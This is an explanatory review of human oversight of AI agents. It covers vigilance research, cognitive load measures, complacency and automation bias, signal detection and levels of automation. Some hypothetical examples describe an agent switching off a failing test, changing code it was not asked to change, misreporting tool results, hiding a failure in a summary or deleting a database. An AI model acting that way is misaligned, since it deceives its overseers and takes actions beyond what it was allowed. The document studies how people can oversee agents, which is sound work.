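# Cognitive load on people who oversee AI agents, and the limits of generative interfaces

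## What does a person do when overseeing an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, to reach a goal a person gave it. Its overseer is the person who must notice, stop or correct what it does wrong. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined similar work by radar operators, pilots and control-room staff since the 1940s. With AI agents, ordinary office workers now do this work too. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and companies that sell AI products tell their customers to check the results.

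Software developers took up agents early, and their work shows what overseeing them involves. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who opens three sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One session builds a feature for the part of a website that visitors see, another fixes a bug on the server, and the third writes tests. The server session stops with a question while the others continue. When the feature is ready, the developer reviews it and asks for a dark colour theme as well. This example is an illustration, but eight of the 14 developers interviewed for the paper said they usually run three sessions. All 14 came from one research organisation and already had long practice with parallel sessions, so the figure describes enthusiasts rather than developers in general.

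These developers stepped in when a session finished, needed an answer, hit an error, or ran far longer than it should have. Questions and errors needed the quickest response, but the developers missed them most often and would return to find a session stuck. Between these events, agents produce more text than anyone can read. Long and colleagues cite measurements of 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) per second for coding agents, against about five for an adult reader. A single agent therefore writes six to nine times as fast as its overseer can read, so the overseer has to choose what to look at.

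### Four forms of oversight work

Oversight begins before the agent starts working. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found four forms of oversight in interviews with 17 developers.

A priori control means setting limits before handing over a task. The developer with three sessions might write a file of standing instructions about the codebase and forbid certain commands. One interviewee kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. Co-planning means settling an approach with the agent before it acts. The developer drafts a plan with the agent and cuts the task into pieces small enough to test separately, sometimes writing the few crucial lines by hand. An interviewee who had skipped this step watched an agent make an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, a conflicting one in another.

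In real-time monitoring, the developer watches the agent's trace, the record of plans, steps, reasons and screenshots that it shows its user, and pauses or stops the agent when it goes wrong. In post hoc review, the developer waits until the agent has finished, then reads the changed lines, runs the tests and sends the work back if something is wrong. The developer has to review the work again after each revision, because an agent that repairs one function may also have altered others without being asked.

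Dhanorkar and colleagues asked developers what they did before, during and after a run, so the division into four forms partly reflects their questions, and they treat it as an organising device. It is still useful because the forms require attention in such different ways. A deny list takes some thought to set up and then works unattended, while monitoring requires attention for as long as the agent runs.

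The overseer usually has another job at the same time. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) stress that users of an agent pursue their own goal while also granting permissions, judging the agent's steps and anticipating their consequences. For example, a developer who wants a feature finished by the evening must also decide whether a command proposed by the server agent is safe to run, and every minute the developer takes to decide delays the feature. Repeated permission requests may lead to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to the requests.

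### Cognitive load, working memory and situation awareness

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on a person's limited attention and working memory, the small store that holds whatever they are thinking about at the moment. Human-factors researchers prefer the term mental workload and have never agreed on its exact meaning. *Human Mental Workload* (Longo, Wickens and colleagues, 2022) reviews 68 definitions and adds its own. Most of them describe a task as using part of a limited pool of mental resources. Load therefore depends on the person as well as the task, since skill and experience reduce it. It also depends on the surroundings. A pupil in a noisy classroom probably has a higher load than one doing the same exercise in a quiet classroom.

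An overseer's working memory fills up quickly. When an agent stops for a decision, the overseer has to keep in mind its goal, its plan, how far it has got and what it has already done, according to Mitchell and colleagues. Someone overseeing three agents has to keep three such sets of information apart. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues would focus on the details in one window and then be unable to remember, or even find, the instructions given in another.

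Cognitive load theory, which comes from research on learning, divides load into three types by source. Intrinsic load comes from the task itself, such as the difficulty of a bug. Extraneous load comes from how the task is presented, such as when a developer has to search through terminal windows for the one that needs an answer. Germane load is the effort of building lasting knowledge, such as an understanding of how the server works. Longo and colleagues caution that nobody has established whether the three types are independent or can be added up. The distinction is still useful as a rough guide for interfaces, because a better screen can remove the searching, but if it also removes the effort of understanding the server, the developer saves work at first and later becomes worse at judging what the agent does.

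Situation awareness is knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what it will do next. For example, the developer sees that the server agent is editing a file, realises that the tests in another session depend on that file, and expects those tests to fail shortly. Someone who has stopped looking at the agents has very little load but no situation awareness. Performance is also not best at the lowest load. *A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload* (Tao, Tan and colleagues, 2019) describes underload, in which a person with too little to do drifts away from the task and performs worse, as an overloaded person does.

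### How researchers measure load

Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from the 1980s. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, by Hart and Staveland, drew on ratings of ten workload factors from 16 experiments. The index has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. NASA describes the overall score as a weighted average of the six. Many researchers now take an unweighted average of ratings from 0 to 100, and *Bringing usability testing to the front lines* calls this version much more common because it is quicker. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high number means the person felt unsuccessful.

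Suppose the developer, after an afternoon with three agents, gives 70 for mental demand, 5 for physical demand, 60 for time pressure, 30 for performance, 65 for effort and 40 for frustration. The unweighted mean is 270 divided by six, or 45. Whether 45 is high depends on what it is compared with. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* gathers scores from 19 articles about a computer test in which people do several cockpit-like tasks at once. The average score was 25.3 for the easy setting and 62.8 for the hard one, but scores ranged from 10 to 56 for the easy settings and from 45 to 77 for the hard ones, so a score of 50 could have come from either. Comparing two conditions in one experiment is therefore far more informative than looking at a single score.

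People normally fill in the questionnaire after the task, as *Synthetic TLX* (2026) notes, and the six scales often rise and fall together, so they give less information than six independent measures would. A boring afternoon with ten frantic minutes in it gets one middling score. But asking more often can itself rouse a person from a monotonous task, according to *Dual Frequency Head Maps*.

Researchers can also measure cognitive load through performance instead of self-report. However, people often try harder when a task gets harder, so their results hold steady while the load rises. To address this, researchers add a second task, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds. Slower or missed responses suggest that the main task leaves little spare capacity. Longo and colleagues point out that the second task may disturb the main one, and that it detects only large changes in load.

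Physiological signals can be used to measure load without the questionnaire or the tone. As load increases, heart rate tends to rise, pupils widen, and electrical activity in the brain shifts between frequency bands. Tao and colleagues reviewed 91 studies and found that such measures tracked workload to a statistically significant degree in 72% of reported uses, but no measure was valid in every kind of task. The 72% is probably an overestimate, because the review included only peer-reviewed journal articles, and null results are less likely to be published. Brighter light also changes pupil size, and physical effort raises heart rate, so a change in either signal may not reflect load. Pupil size also stops responding to load once a person is overloaded.

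Questionnaires, performance and bodily signs can give different results for the same hour of work, so Longo and colleagues recommend using them together. Even together, they cannot show whether oversight is working, because a developer who approves everything without reading it would report little effort, answer every tone promptly and have a calm pulse.

### Complacency, bias and overreliance

Automation complacency, automation bias and overreliance are terms for lapses in checking that are often confused. Suppose the server agent has repaired several bugs in a row without a mistake. During the next repair, the developer is absorbed in the new feature and checks the server session less than the agent's actual reliability warrants, so they miss the agent switching off a failing test. This is automation complacency, which typically appears when other tasks compete for attention. The agent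 then recommends a setting for a software library that the developer has never used, and the developer adopts it without opening the library's documentation. This is automation bias, in which a person uses an automated recommendation in place of their own search for information. The setting turns out to be wrong, so the developer's acceptance of it is also overreliance, which means accepting an automated output or action that is wrong.

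Complacency therefore describes how much the developer checks, bias describes what the developer relies on as evidence, and overreliance describes the outcome. If the setting had happened to be right, the developer's checking would have been just as poor, but there would have been no overreliance. Conversely, a developer can read every line carefully and still accept a subtle error. Bias can also have causes other than carelessness. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that with an unfamiliar library "I usually will have to trust the model", because they had no knowledge of their own to check it against.

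### Hits, misses, false alarms and base rates

An overseer's decision to stop an action or let it through has four possible results. Stopping a harmful action is a hit, and letting one through is a miss. Stopping a harmless action is a false alarm, and the fourth result is a harmless action that goes ahead. The base rate is the share of actions that are harmful. The table covers 10,000 agent actions reviewed by an imaginary overseer who stops 80% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones.

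| | Base rate 2% (200 harmful actions) | Base rate 0.2% (20 harmful actions) |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 160 | 16 |
| Misses | 40 | 4 |
| False alarms | 490 | 499 |
| Harmless actions allowed | 9,310 | 9,481 |
| Share of stops that were right | 25% | 3% |

The overseer is equally good in both columns. The agent in the right-hand column makes a tenth as many errors, so only about one stop in 32 is justified, compared with one in four in the left-hand column. Checking therefore looks like a waste of time to the overseer, even though four harmful actions still get through.

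Overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance in such work. At the lower base rate, this overseer decides correctly in 95% of cases, while a person who approves everything unread is correct in 99.8%. The hit rate alone can also mislead, because an overseer who becomes stricter will catch more harmful actions but also block more harmless ones. An experiment must therefore measure both hits and false alarms to show that a new display helps people tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The right balance between the two depends on how the harm from a miss, which may be the loss of a database, compares with the delay from a false alarm, which may be a minute.

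### Interfaces that take a goal or build a screen

In an intent-based interface, the user states the outcome they want and the system chooses the steps. For example, a developer asks an agent to stop the login page from rejecting valid passwords, and the agent finds the relevant files and changes them.

A generative interface is a screen whose layout and controls a model creates for a particular request. For the developer with three agents, it might show a map of the files each agent has changed, with an undo button beside every change.

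Intent-based and generative interfaces are both meant to reduce the overseer's work, but both make the overseer rely on a model's choices to see what the agent did. For example, a map of changed files is quicker to read than the files themselves, but an error that the map leaves out is harder to find. This raises the questions of how much oversight of AI agents people can sustain before their checking lapses, and whether these interfaces reduce the load of that oversight or add to it.

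## How well can people watch a system that rarely fails?

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. On each long flight, an observer watched a screen for the small blips that indicated a submarine. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on watchkeeping, reports that these observers missed more blips as a patrol went on, even though they were well trained and had good reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. His experiments, published in 1948, began the laboratory study of vigilance, or sustained attention to rare signals.

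### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a blank white dial. A six-inch pointer moved round it in equal steps, one per second, but occasionally skipped a step, and participants had to report each skip. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, so about 1% of its movements were signals. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes versions of the test in which people watched for one hour, for two hours, or for two half-hours separated by a half-hour rest.

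Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. The half-hour rest restored it completely. In another version, participants watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made them perform worse overall, but Shalev reports a sharp improvement when it came. Mackworth also warned some participants that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone and that they should then expect more skips, but the warning had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, attributes the call's benefit to the interruption, because urging people to be especially attentive did nothing.

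Researchers call the fall in detection the vigilance decrement, and they have since found it in many tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* plots results from three laboratories. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one and from about 70% to a little over 50% in the other two. People still caught at least half the signals after more than an hour, so they had not stopped watching. Teichner (1972) compared 37 studies that used simple signals and found that the starting level of detection was one of the main influences on how many signals people detected. Shorter shifts will therefore do little to help a developer who cannot spot an agent's mistakes even when fresh.

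### Is watching boring or hard?

The older explanation of the decrement, called underload, is that watching is boring, so the watcher becomes less aroused. In this account, as Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues (2008) describe it, the watcher withdraws attentional control because the workload is too low. Mackworth's results give this some support. A telephone call revived his participants, and he later found that amphetamine, a stimulant, reduced the decline. But heart rate and skin conductance, two common signs of arousal, do not reliably rise and fall with vigilance.

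The rival explanation, resource theory, is that watching is hard because each judgment draws on a limited supply of mental resources, and the task gives that supply no time to recover. Mackworth's participants had to judge 3,600 pointer movements an hour, almost none of which was the signal they were watching for. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviews evidence on the kinds of task, reported workload, brain activity and stress. People who had kept watch felt less engaged and more distressed afterwards, and the change was larger after harder tasks. Grier et al. (2003) also cite findings that vigilance tasks impose a substantial workload, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that people fail at them because they have nothing to do. Helton and Russell (2015) add that resource theory concerns the specific executive processes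 that control attention, not willpower in general.

The effects of event timing also support resource theory, since boredom would not obviously produce them. When harmless events come faster, people detect fewer signals and their detection rate declines more steeply over time, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. Performance also suffers when events come at irregular intervals, because the watcher can no longer rest between them.

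Workload questionnaires are weaker evidence, because someone forcing themselves to watch a dull screen will report effort and frustration under either explanation. Both explanations are probably partly right, because the task is dull and keeping attention on something dull takes effort. But they imply opposite remedies, since an employer should give bored overseers more to do and exhausted ones less.

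Giving overseers more work may not keep them alert, because experiments with more demanding watches have had mixed results. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes one in which people monitored three displays at once and began to get worse from the first signal. In other experiments, people monitored between six and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in performance, although they missed many signals throughout. A later group of researchers found that extra mental demand helped only up to a rather low level, after which the decline returned.

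### What changes when people start missing signals

A watcher who misses more signals may have become worse at telling them from harmless events, or may have become more reluctant to report them. Since the early 1960s, researchers have used signal detection theory to separate the two. In this theory, each event gives the watcher some amount of evidence that it is a signal. Signals give more evidence on average, but some harmless events give more than some signals do, so the watcher must choose a criterion, the amount of evidence at which to report one.

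Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It can be calculated from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, and c measures the criterion, with higher values meaning a stricter one. The imaginary overseer who stops 80% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones has a d′ of 2.49. Suppose an hour later this overseer stops only 60% of the harmful actions. The table gives three ways that could happen.

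| State of the overseer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Stricter criterion, same sensitivity | 60% | 1.3% | 2.49 | 0.99 |
| Lower sensitivity, same criterion | 60% | 14.5% | 1.31 | 0.40 |
| Not looking for a quarter of the time | 60% | 3.8% | 2.03 | 0.76 |

The problem in the last row is hard for researchers to identify from average results. An overseer who looks away for 15 minutes in every hour neither stops harmful actions nor raises false alarms during that time. Averaged over the hour, the results look as if the overseer had adopted a stricter criterion and lost some sensitivity, although both stay the same while the overseer is looking.

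*The vigilance decrement* describes 60 years of disagreement about the explanation. In 1977 John Swets, one of the theory's developers, concluded that watchers consistently become stricter and that their sensitivity usually doesn't fall. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, such as the loudness of an earlier tone. See and colleagues' 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies, however, found that sensitivity fell in most of the 138 experimental conditions, with an average effect of 0.73 on a standardised scale. The 2025 review casts doubt on how far sensitivity really falls, partly because many experiments produce very few false alarms and partly because participants may have stopped attending for a while.

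A clearer display helps overseers who can no longer tell good actions from bad ones, but not those who are looking at another window.

### Why people miss rare errors more often

Errors are easier to miss when they are rarer, even if each one is just as visible. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and looked for rows in which one disk was slightly larger than the others. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. When larger disks were rare, people reported a smaller share of them but also raised fewer false alarms, so they were more reluctant to report one.

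Later experiments on visual search, in which people look for an object in a cluttered picture, found the same effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects, a task modelled on screening luggage. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also stopped searching sooner when tools were rare, since "nothing there" was nearly always the right answer.

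In some of these misses, people had seen the target but had already pressed the key for "nothing there" out of habit. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people correct their previous answer, many did so. An undo button might help an overseer who makes this kind of mistake, if the action is reversible, but it cannot help someone who stopped searching before reaching the error.

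Becoming stricter when signals are rare is also what signal detection theory recommends. If p is the base rate, the best policy is to intervene only when

(likelihood of the evidence if the action is harmful) ÷ (likelihood if it is harmless) > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 49 at a base rate of 2% and 499 at a base rate of 0.2%. So when an agent makes a tenth as many errors, its overseer should demand about ten times as much evidence. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the thresholds drop to about 0.5 and 5, so a slight suspicion is enough at 2% and a fairly weak one is enough at 0.2%. The danger is that people learn the base rate from a long run of harmless actions but may never have experienced the harm from a serious miss.

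Early experience also has a lasting effect. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who first trained with frequent signals later did better than people who trained with rare ones, regardless of how often signals appeared in the later test. Someone who starts overseeing an agent when it makes few errors may therefore be worse at noticing errors later.

### Watching while doing something else

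Mackworth's participants mostly had a single job, but the overseer of an AI agent usually has other work too. Experiments on cockpit automation come closer to that situation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which 24 adults used a simple flight simulation with three tasks. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and balanced the fuel in two tanks by switching pumps on and off, while an automatic system looked after four gauges.

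Sixteen times every ten minutes, one of the gauges drifted from its normal position. Usually the automation detected the fault, lit a red warning and corrected it within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to see the drift and press a key. For half the participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for some of them and nine for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels from one block to the next. Average reliability was about 72% in both halves, so they differed only in how steady it was.

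The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten-minute block. In each of the 11 later blocks, the group with varying reliability caught significantly more of the automation's failures. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off without warning, so participants had to find every fault on the gauges themselves. The constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up with the other group.

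Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the difference to a mindset that people form when they first encounter a device and that repetition reinforces. If the automation always behaves the same way, nothing prompts them to revise their opinion of it. The groups did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the better monitors did not succeed by neglecting those tasks.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, who published the comparison between constant and varying reliability in 1993, found that the gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. A drifting gauge stayed wrong for ten seconds, much longer than a skip of Mackworth's pointer, which may explain why his results seem to conflict with these. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that longer signals are easier to detect, up to about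 four seconds. Someone with nothing else to do would probably look at each gauge at least once during a ten-second fault.

In these experiments the automation failed at least twice in ten minutes. Good automation fails much less often, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, had it fail once in a 30-minute session. Only about half of the participants noticed the failure when they had other tasks to do, and they noticed it more often when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. One failure per person is a crude measure, because each participant either catches it or doesn't, but it is much closer to the problem of overseeing an agent that works well all week and then deletes the wrong folder.

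In experiments on automation bias, the machine gives advice. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the other instruments were always right. People with the aid missed events that it failed to point out (errors of omission) and followed wrong advice that the other instruments contradicted (errors of commission). People without the aid monitored better because they had to look at the instruments.

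### Experts, practice and attention

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both come from the way people allocate attention. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, as in the flight simulation, where people shifted their attention from the automated gauges to the tasks that weren't automated. Both problems affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevent automation bias.

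This account makes complacency seem less like a character flaw. A person doing three tasks at once must neglect something, and the obvious choice is the task a machine already does. The account also explains why telling people to be careful achieves so little, since it doesn't give them more attention to divide among the tasks.

Practice makes people better at their manual tasks, which might free some attention for monitoring. But practice with a reliable machine also gives them evidence that it does not need watching, and experts have had more of both the practice and the evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey do not claim that all training is useless, and training in which people experience automation failures differs from simple repetition.

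### When a miss is not complacency

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that researchers had been too quick to blame the people in these experiments. Because nobody can look everywhere at once, an ideal monitor would look at each part of a system as often as its failure rate and the consequences of a failure warranted, and so would rarely look at a very reliable part. Such a monitor would still miss failures that came and went between two looks. To prove complacency, a researcher has to show that the person looked less often than was optimal, not just that they missed a failure.

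The objection is easy to see with numbers. Suppose that checking an agent's action takes one minute, that the overseer catches 80% of harmful actions when checking, and that a harmful action costs five hours to repair. Leaving false alarms aside, a check saves on average

base rate × 0.8 × 300 minutes

At a base rate of 2%, a check saves 4.8 minutes on average and is well worth making. At 0.2%, it saves about half a minute, so a sensible overseer would skip it and accept the occasional loss of five hours. If the repair would take 100 hours, the average saving at 0.2% rises to 9.6 minutes, and the overseer should check every time. Whether the developer who ignores the server agent is complacent therefore depends on how much damage that agent can do.

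The flight simulation is open to this criticism. The experimenters told participants that the gauges would be automated and that they should focus on the joystick and the fuel, but also to watch for failures. A missed fault had little consequence because it corrected itself after ten seconds. The experimenters did not state how much a missed fault mattered compared with poor joystick control, so nobody can calculate how often the participants should have looked at the gauges.

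One result counts against a purely rational explanation. Within the constant-reliability group, some people had seven failures to catch in every block and others had two. An ideal monitor would have checked the less reliable automation more often, but the two subgroups did not differ significantly in detection. The whole experiment had only 24 people, though, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The varying-reliability group's advantage is consistent with rational monitoring, because when a machine's reliability keeps changing, it makes sense to look more often to find out how reliable it currently is.

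The better reply to Moray and Inagaki is to measure where people look. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, recorded the eye movements of air traffic controllers who used an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting courses. Fewer controllers noticed a conflict when the aid failed to warn them than when they worked without the aid, and those who missed it had looked at the radar display less. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded which readings people checked before accepting an automated fault diagnosis and compared them with the readings needed to verify it. People checked fewer readings than they needed to, but those who had experienced failures of the aid during training checked more than the others.

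These studies show that people do look less, which addresses the objection that researchers had inferred inattention from misses alone. They don't fully settle whether people look less than they should, because verifying every diagnosis may itself waste time. The term "complacency" is safest where someone has worked out how much checking the stakes justify, and nobody has done this for most office work with AI agents.

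### From gauges to text

The competition for attention applies most directly to AI agents. The developer with three sessions is much like a participant holding a joystick while a machine monitors the gauges, and will usually attend more to the feature they are building themselves. The effect of rarity should also apply, since it appears with clock hands, disks and cluttered pictures. A better agent will make fewer errors, and its overseer will probably catch a smaller share of them. Total harm may still fall. At the base rates used earlier, a tenfold drop in errors leaves 20 harmful actions. Even if the overseer stops none of them, that is fewer than the 40 a careful overseer would miss at the higher rate. This holds only if the remaining errors are no more serious than before.

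The half-hour limit transfers less well to reviewing an agent's code. Mackworth's skips vanished at once, while a changed line of code stays there until someone reads it. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals remain in view. Mackworth's test resembles watching an agent's trace scroll past, but not reading the finished changes, because a developer can take a break from reading without missing anything. Reviewers certainly get tired, but the clock experiments are poor evidence of how quickly.

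The largest difference is in what the overseer has to recognise. Every participant in these experiments knew exactly what a signal looked like. An agent's overseer has to judge text, code and actions, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that there is often no single correct answer to compare these with. An agent may call a real tool with the wrong settings, misreport what the tool returned, or write a summary that conceals a failure. In the last case the trace may contain no visible signal, so even a fully alert person would miss the error.

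This also limits what training can do. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which people practised a detection task for several hundred trials, until they could do it almost automatically, and then showed no vigilance decrement. Such practice works when the signal is always the same. An agent's next error may look nothing like its last one, so judging its work remains slow and effortful. Judging also requires knowledge of the subject, which people may lose if they stop doing the work themselves.

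The flight simulation also gave participants quick feedback. The pointer jumped back to the centre as soon as a participant caught a fault, and people in the varying-reliability group were soon reminded that the automation could fail. A developer who approves a faulty change, by contrast, may learn of it weeks later or never. An agent's reliability varies a good deal from task to task, which should keep its overseer alert, but only if the overseer finds out about the failures.

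## Does more automation make the overseer's job easier?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that when more of a job is automated, the work left to people may be harder than the original job. She was writing mainly about people who run industrial plants, and she relied more on reasoning than on data. Researchers have since tested parts of her argument, mostly in laboratories.

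### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator brings an industrial plant to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching a screen, the experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner again, and then cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction.

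Operators' knowledge also fades when they don't use it. People quickly recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Bainbridge noted that those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. A takeover usually means that something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than normal, but is likely to have the opposite.

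Apart from the lapses of attention that Mackworth measured, operators have trouble monitoring a computer because it was installed to decide faster than a person and take more into account. They cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because people still made each decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

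She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents. Much of it fits, but overseers of agents have one advantage over many plant operators. Bainbridge's hardest cases were processes that nobody can simply stop, such as an aircraft in flight, whereas a developer can usually pause a coding agent and spend an hour reading before doing anything else. Pausing doesn't help if the agent has already deleted a database or emailed customers.

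### Stages and levels of automation

"More automation" can mean several things. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a model that separates the type of automation from its level. *What to Automate* (2013) explains that the type is the part of a person's information processing that the machine supports, and the level is how control is divided between person and machine. The model's four types are successive stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

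In the earlier example of the login page that rejects valid passwords, an agent could collect the error logs, work out the cause, choose a repair and change the code. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a developer might let the agent read every log without being asked but still choose the repair themselves. The model has a scale of ten levels for that choice, and the table applies six of them to the login page.

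| Level | Who chooses the repair? |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer chooses without help. |
| 4 | The agent suggests one repair, and the developer decides what to do. |
| 5 | The agent suggests a repair and makes it if the developer approves. |
| 6 | The agent announces a repair and makes it unless the developer objects within a set time. |
| 7 | The agent makes the repair and then tells the developer. |
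| 10 | The agent decides everything and ignores the developer. |

A higher level or a later stage means a higher degree of automation. Researchers can use this to rank systems, but not to measure how far apart they are. They also cannot use it to rank an agent that diagnoses alone and leaves the repair to the developer against one that only suggests a diagnosis but makes the repair alone.

Some practitioners have found such scales too rigid. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, describe airlines that based policies on a fixed hierarchy of levels and later dropped them, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other aids on and off in many combinations. Similarly, no single level describes a coding agent if the developer lets it run tests freely, requires approval before it installs anything and forbids it to touch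 the live website. The scale works better for describing one decision than a whole agent.

### Taking over after a failure

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested what happens when a person has to take back a task from a machine. Participants made navigation decisions, some on their own and others with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. The system's role ranged from advising to deciding alone. Then the system failed, and everyone had to decide for themselves.

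People who had used the system took longer to decide just after it failed, and full automation had the worst effect. They also had lower situation awareness. They took in the facts about as well as people working by hand but understood less of what they meant. Endsley and Kiris attribute this to a shift from actively working on a problem to passively receiving the answer. Researchers call the result the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

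Reported workload did not differ reliably between the levels of automation, so the participants with full automation lost understanding without getting a clearly easier job. They had only a single laboratory task to attend to, which shows that people can fall out of the loop even without other demands on their attention.

People may not realise how much awareness they lose when they use automation. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes an experiment at Macquarie University in which drivers using automation recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand, yet overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond. An overseer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they could take over.

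### What 18 experiments found

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the result in a later reply to critics, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The lumberjack effect, named after the saying about trees that "the higher they are, the harder they fall", is that more automation should improve results while it works and make them worse when it fails.

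The original papers rarely gave the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis worked with rankings. It ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, and treated two results as tied if they did not differ significantly. It then calculated Kendall's tau, which compares the conditions two at a time. Without ties, the formula is

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

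τ is +1 if every increase in automation raises the result and −1 if every increase lowers it. Three degrees of automation make three pairs, so if the result rises with automation in two pairs and falls in the third, τ is one third. The table gives the averages.

| Result | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on a second task meanwhile | 8 | +0.29 |
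| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after taking over from failed automation | 9 | −0.34 |

Of these results, the benefit while the automation works is the most certain and the reduction in workload is the least. Six experiments found that more automation lowered reported workload, four found no difference and two found that it raised it. The paper gives a p value of 0.056 for the average effect, but its test statistic (−1.28, from 12 experiments) corresponds to about 0.11, so the average could easily be due to chance.

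Whether automation relieves people probably depends on how busy they already are. Bainbridge cites work by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of workload in some experiments and about the same workload as manual driving in others.

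Treating non-significant differences as ties also discards information, especially from small experiments. For example, the air traffic controllers missed more conflicts when their warning aid failed, but this result counts as no effect because the difference was not statistically significant.

### Where the losses become marked

The losses after a failure were largest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the average τ was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after it failed. The explanation is similar to that of Endsley and Kiris. A person must understand the situation to choose an action, but can accept the automation's choice without that understanding.

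The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a takeover. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey carried out both, and two of these three researchers also worked on the meta-analysis. The dividing line is therefore a plausible hypothesis with little evidence behind it.

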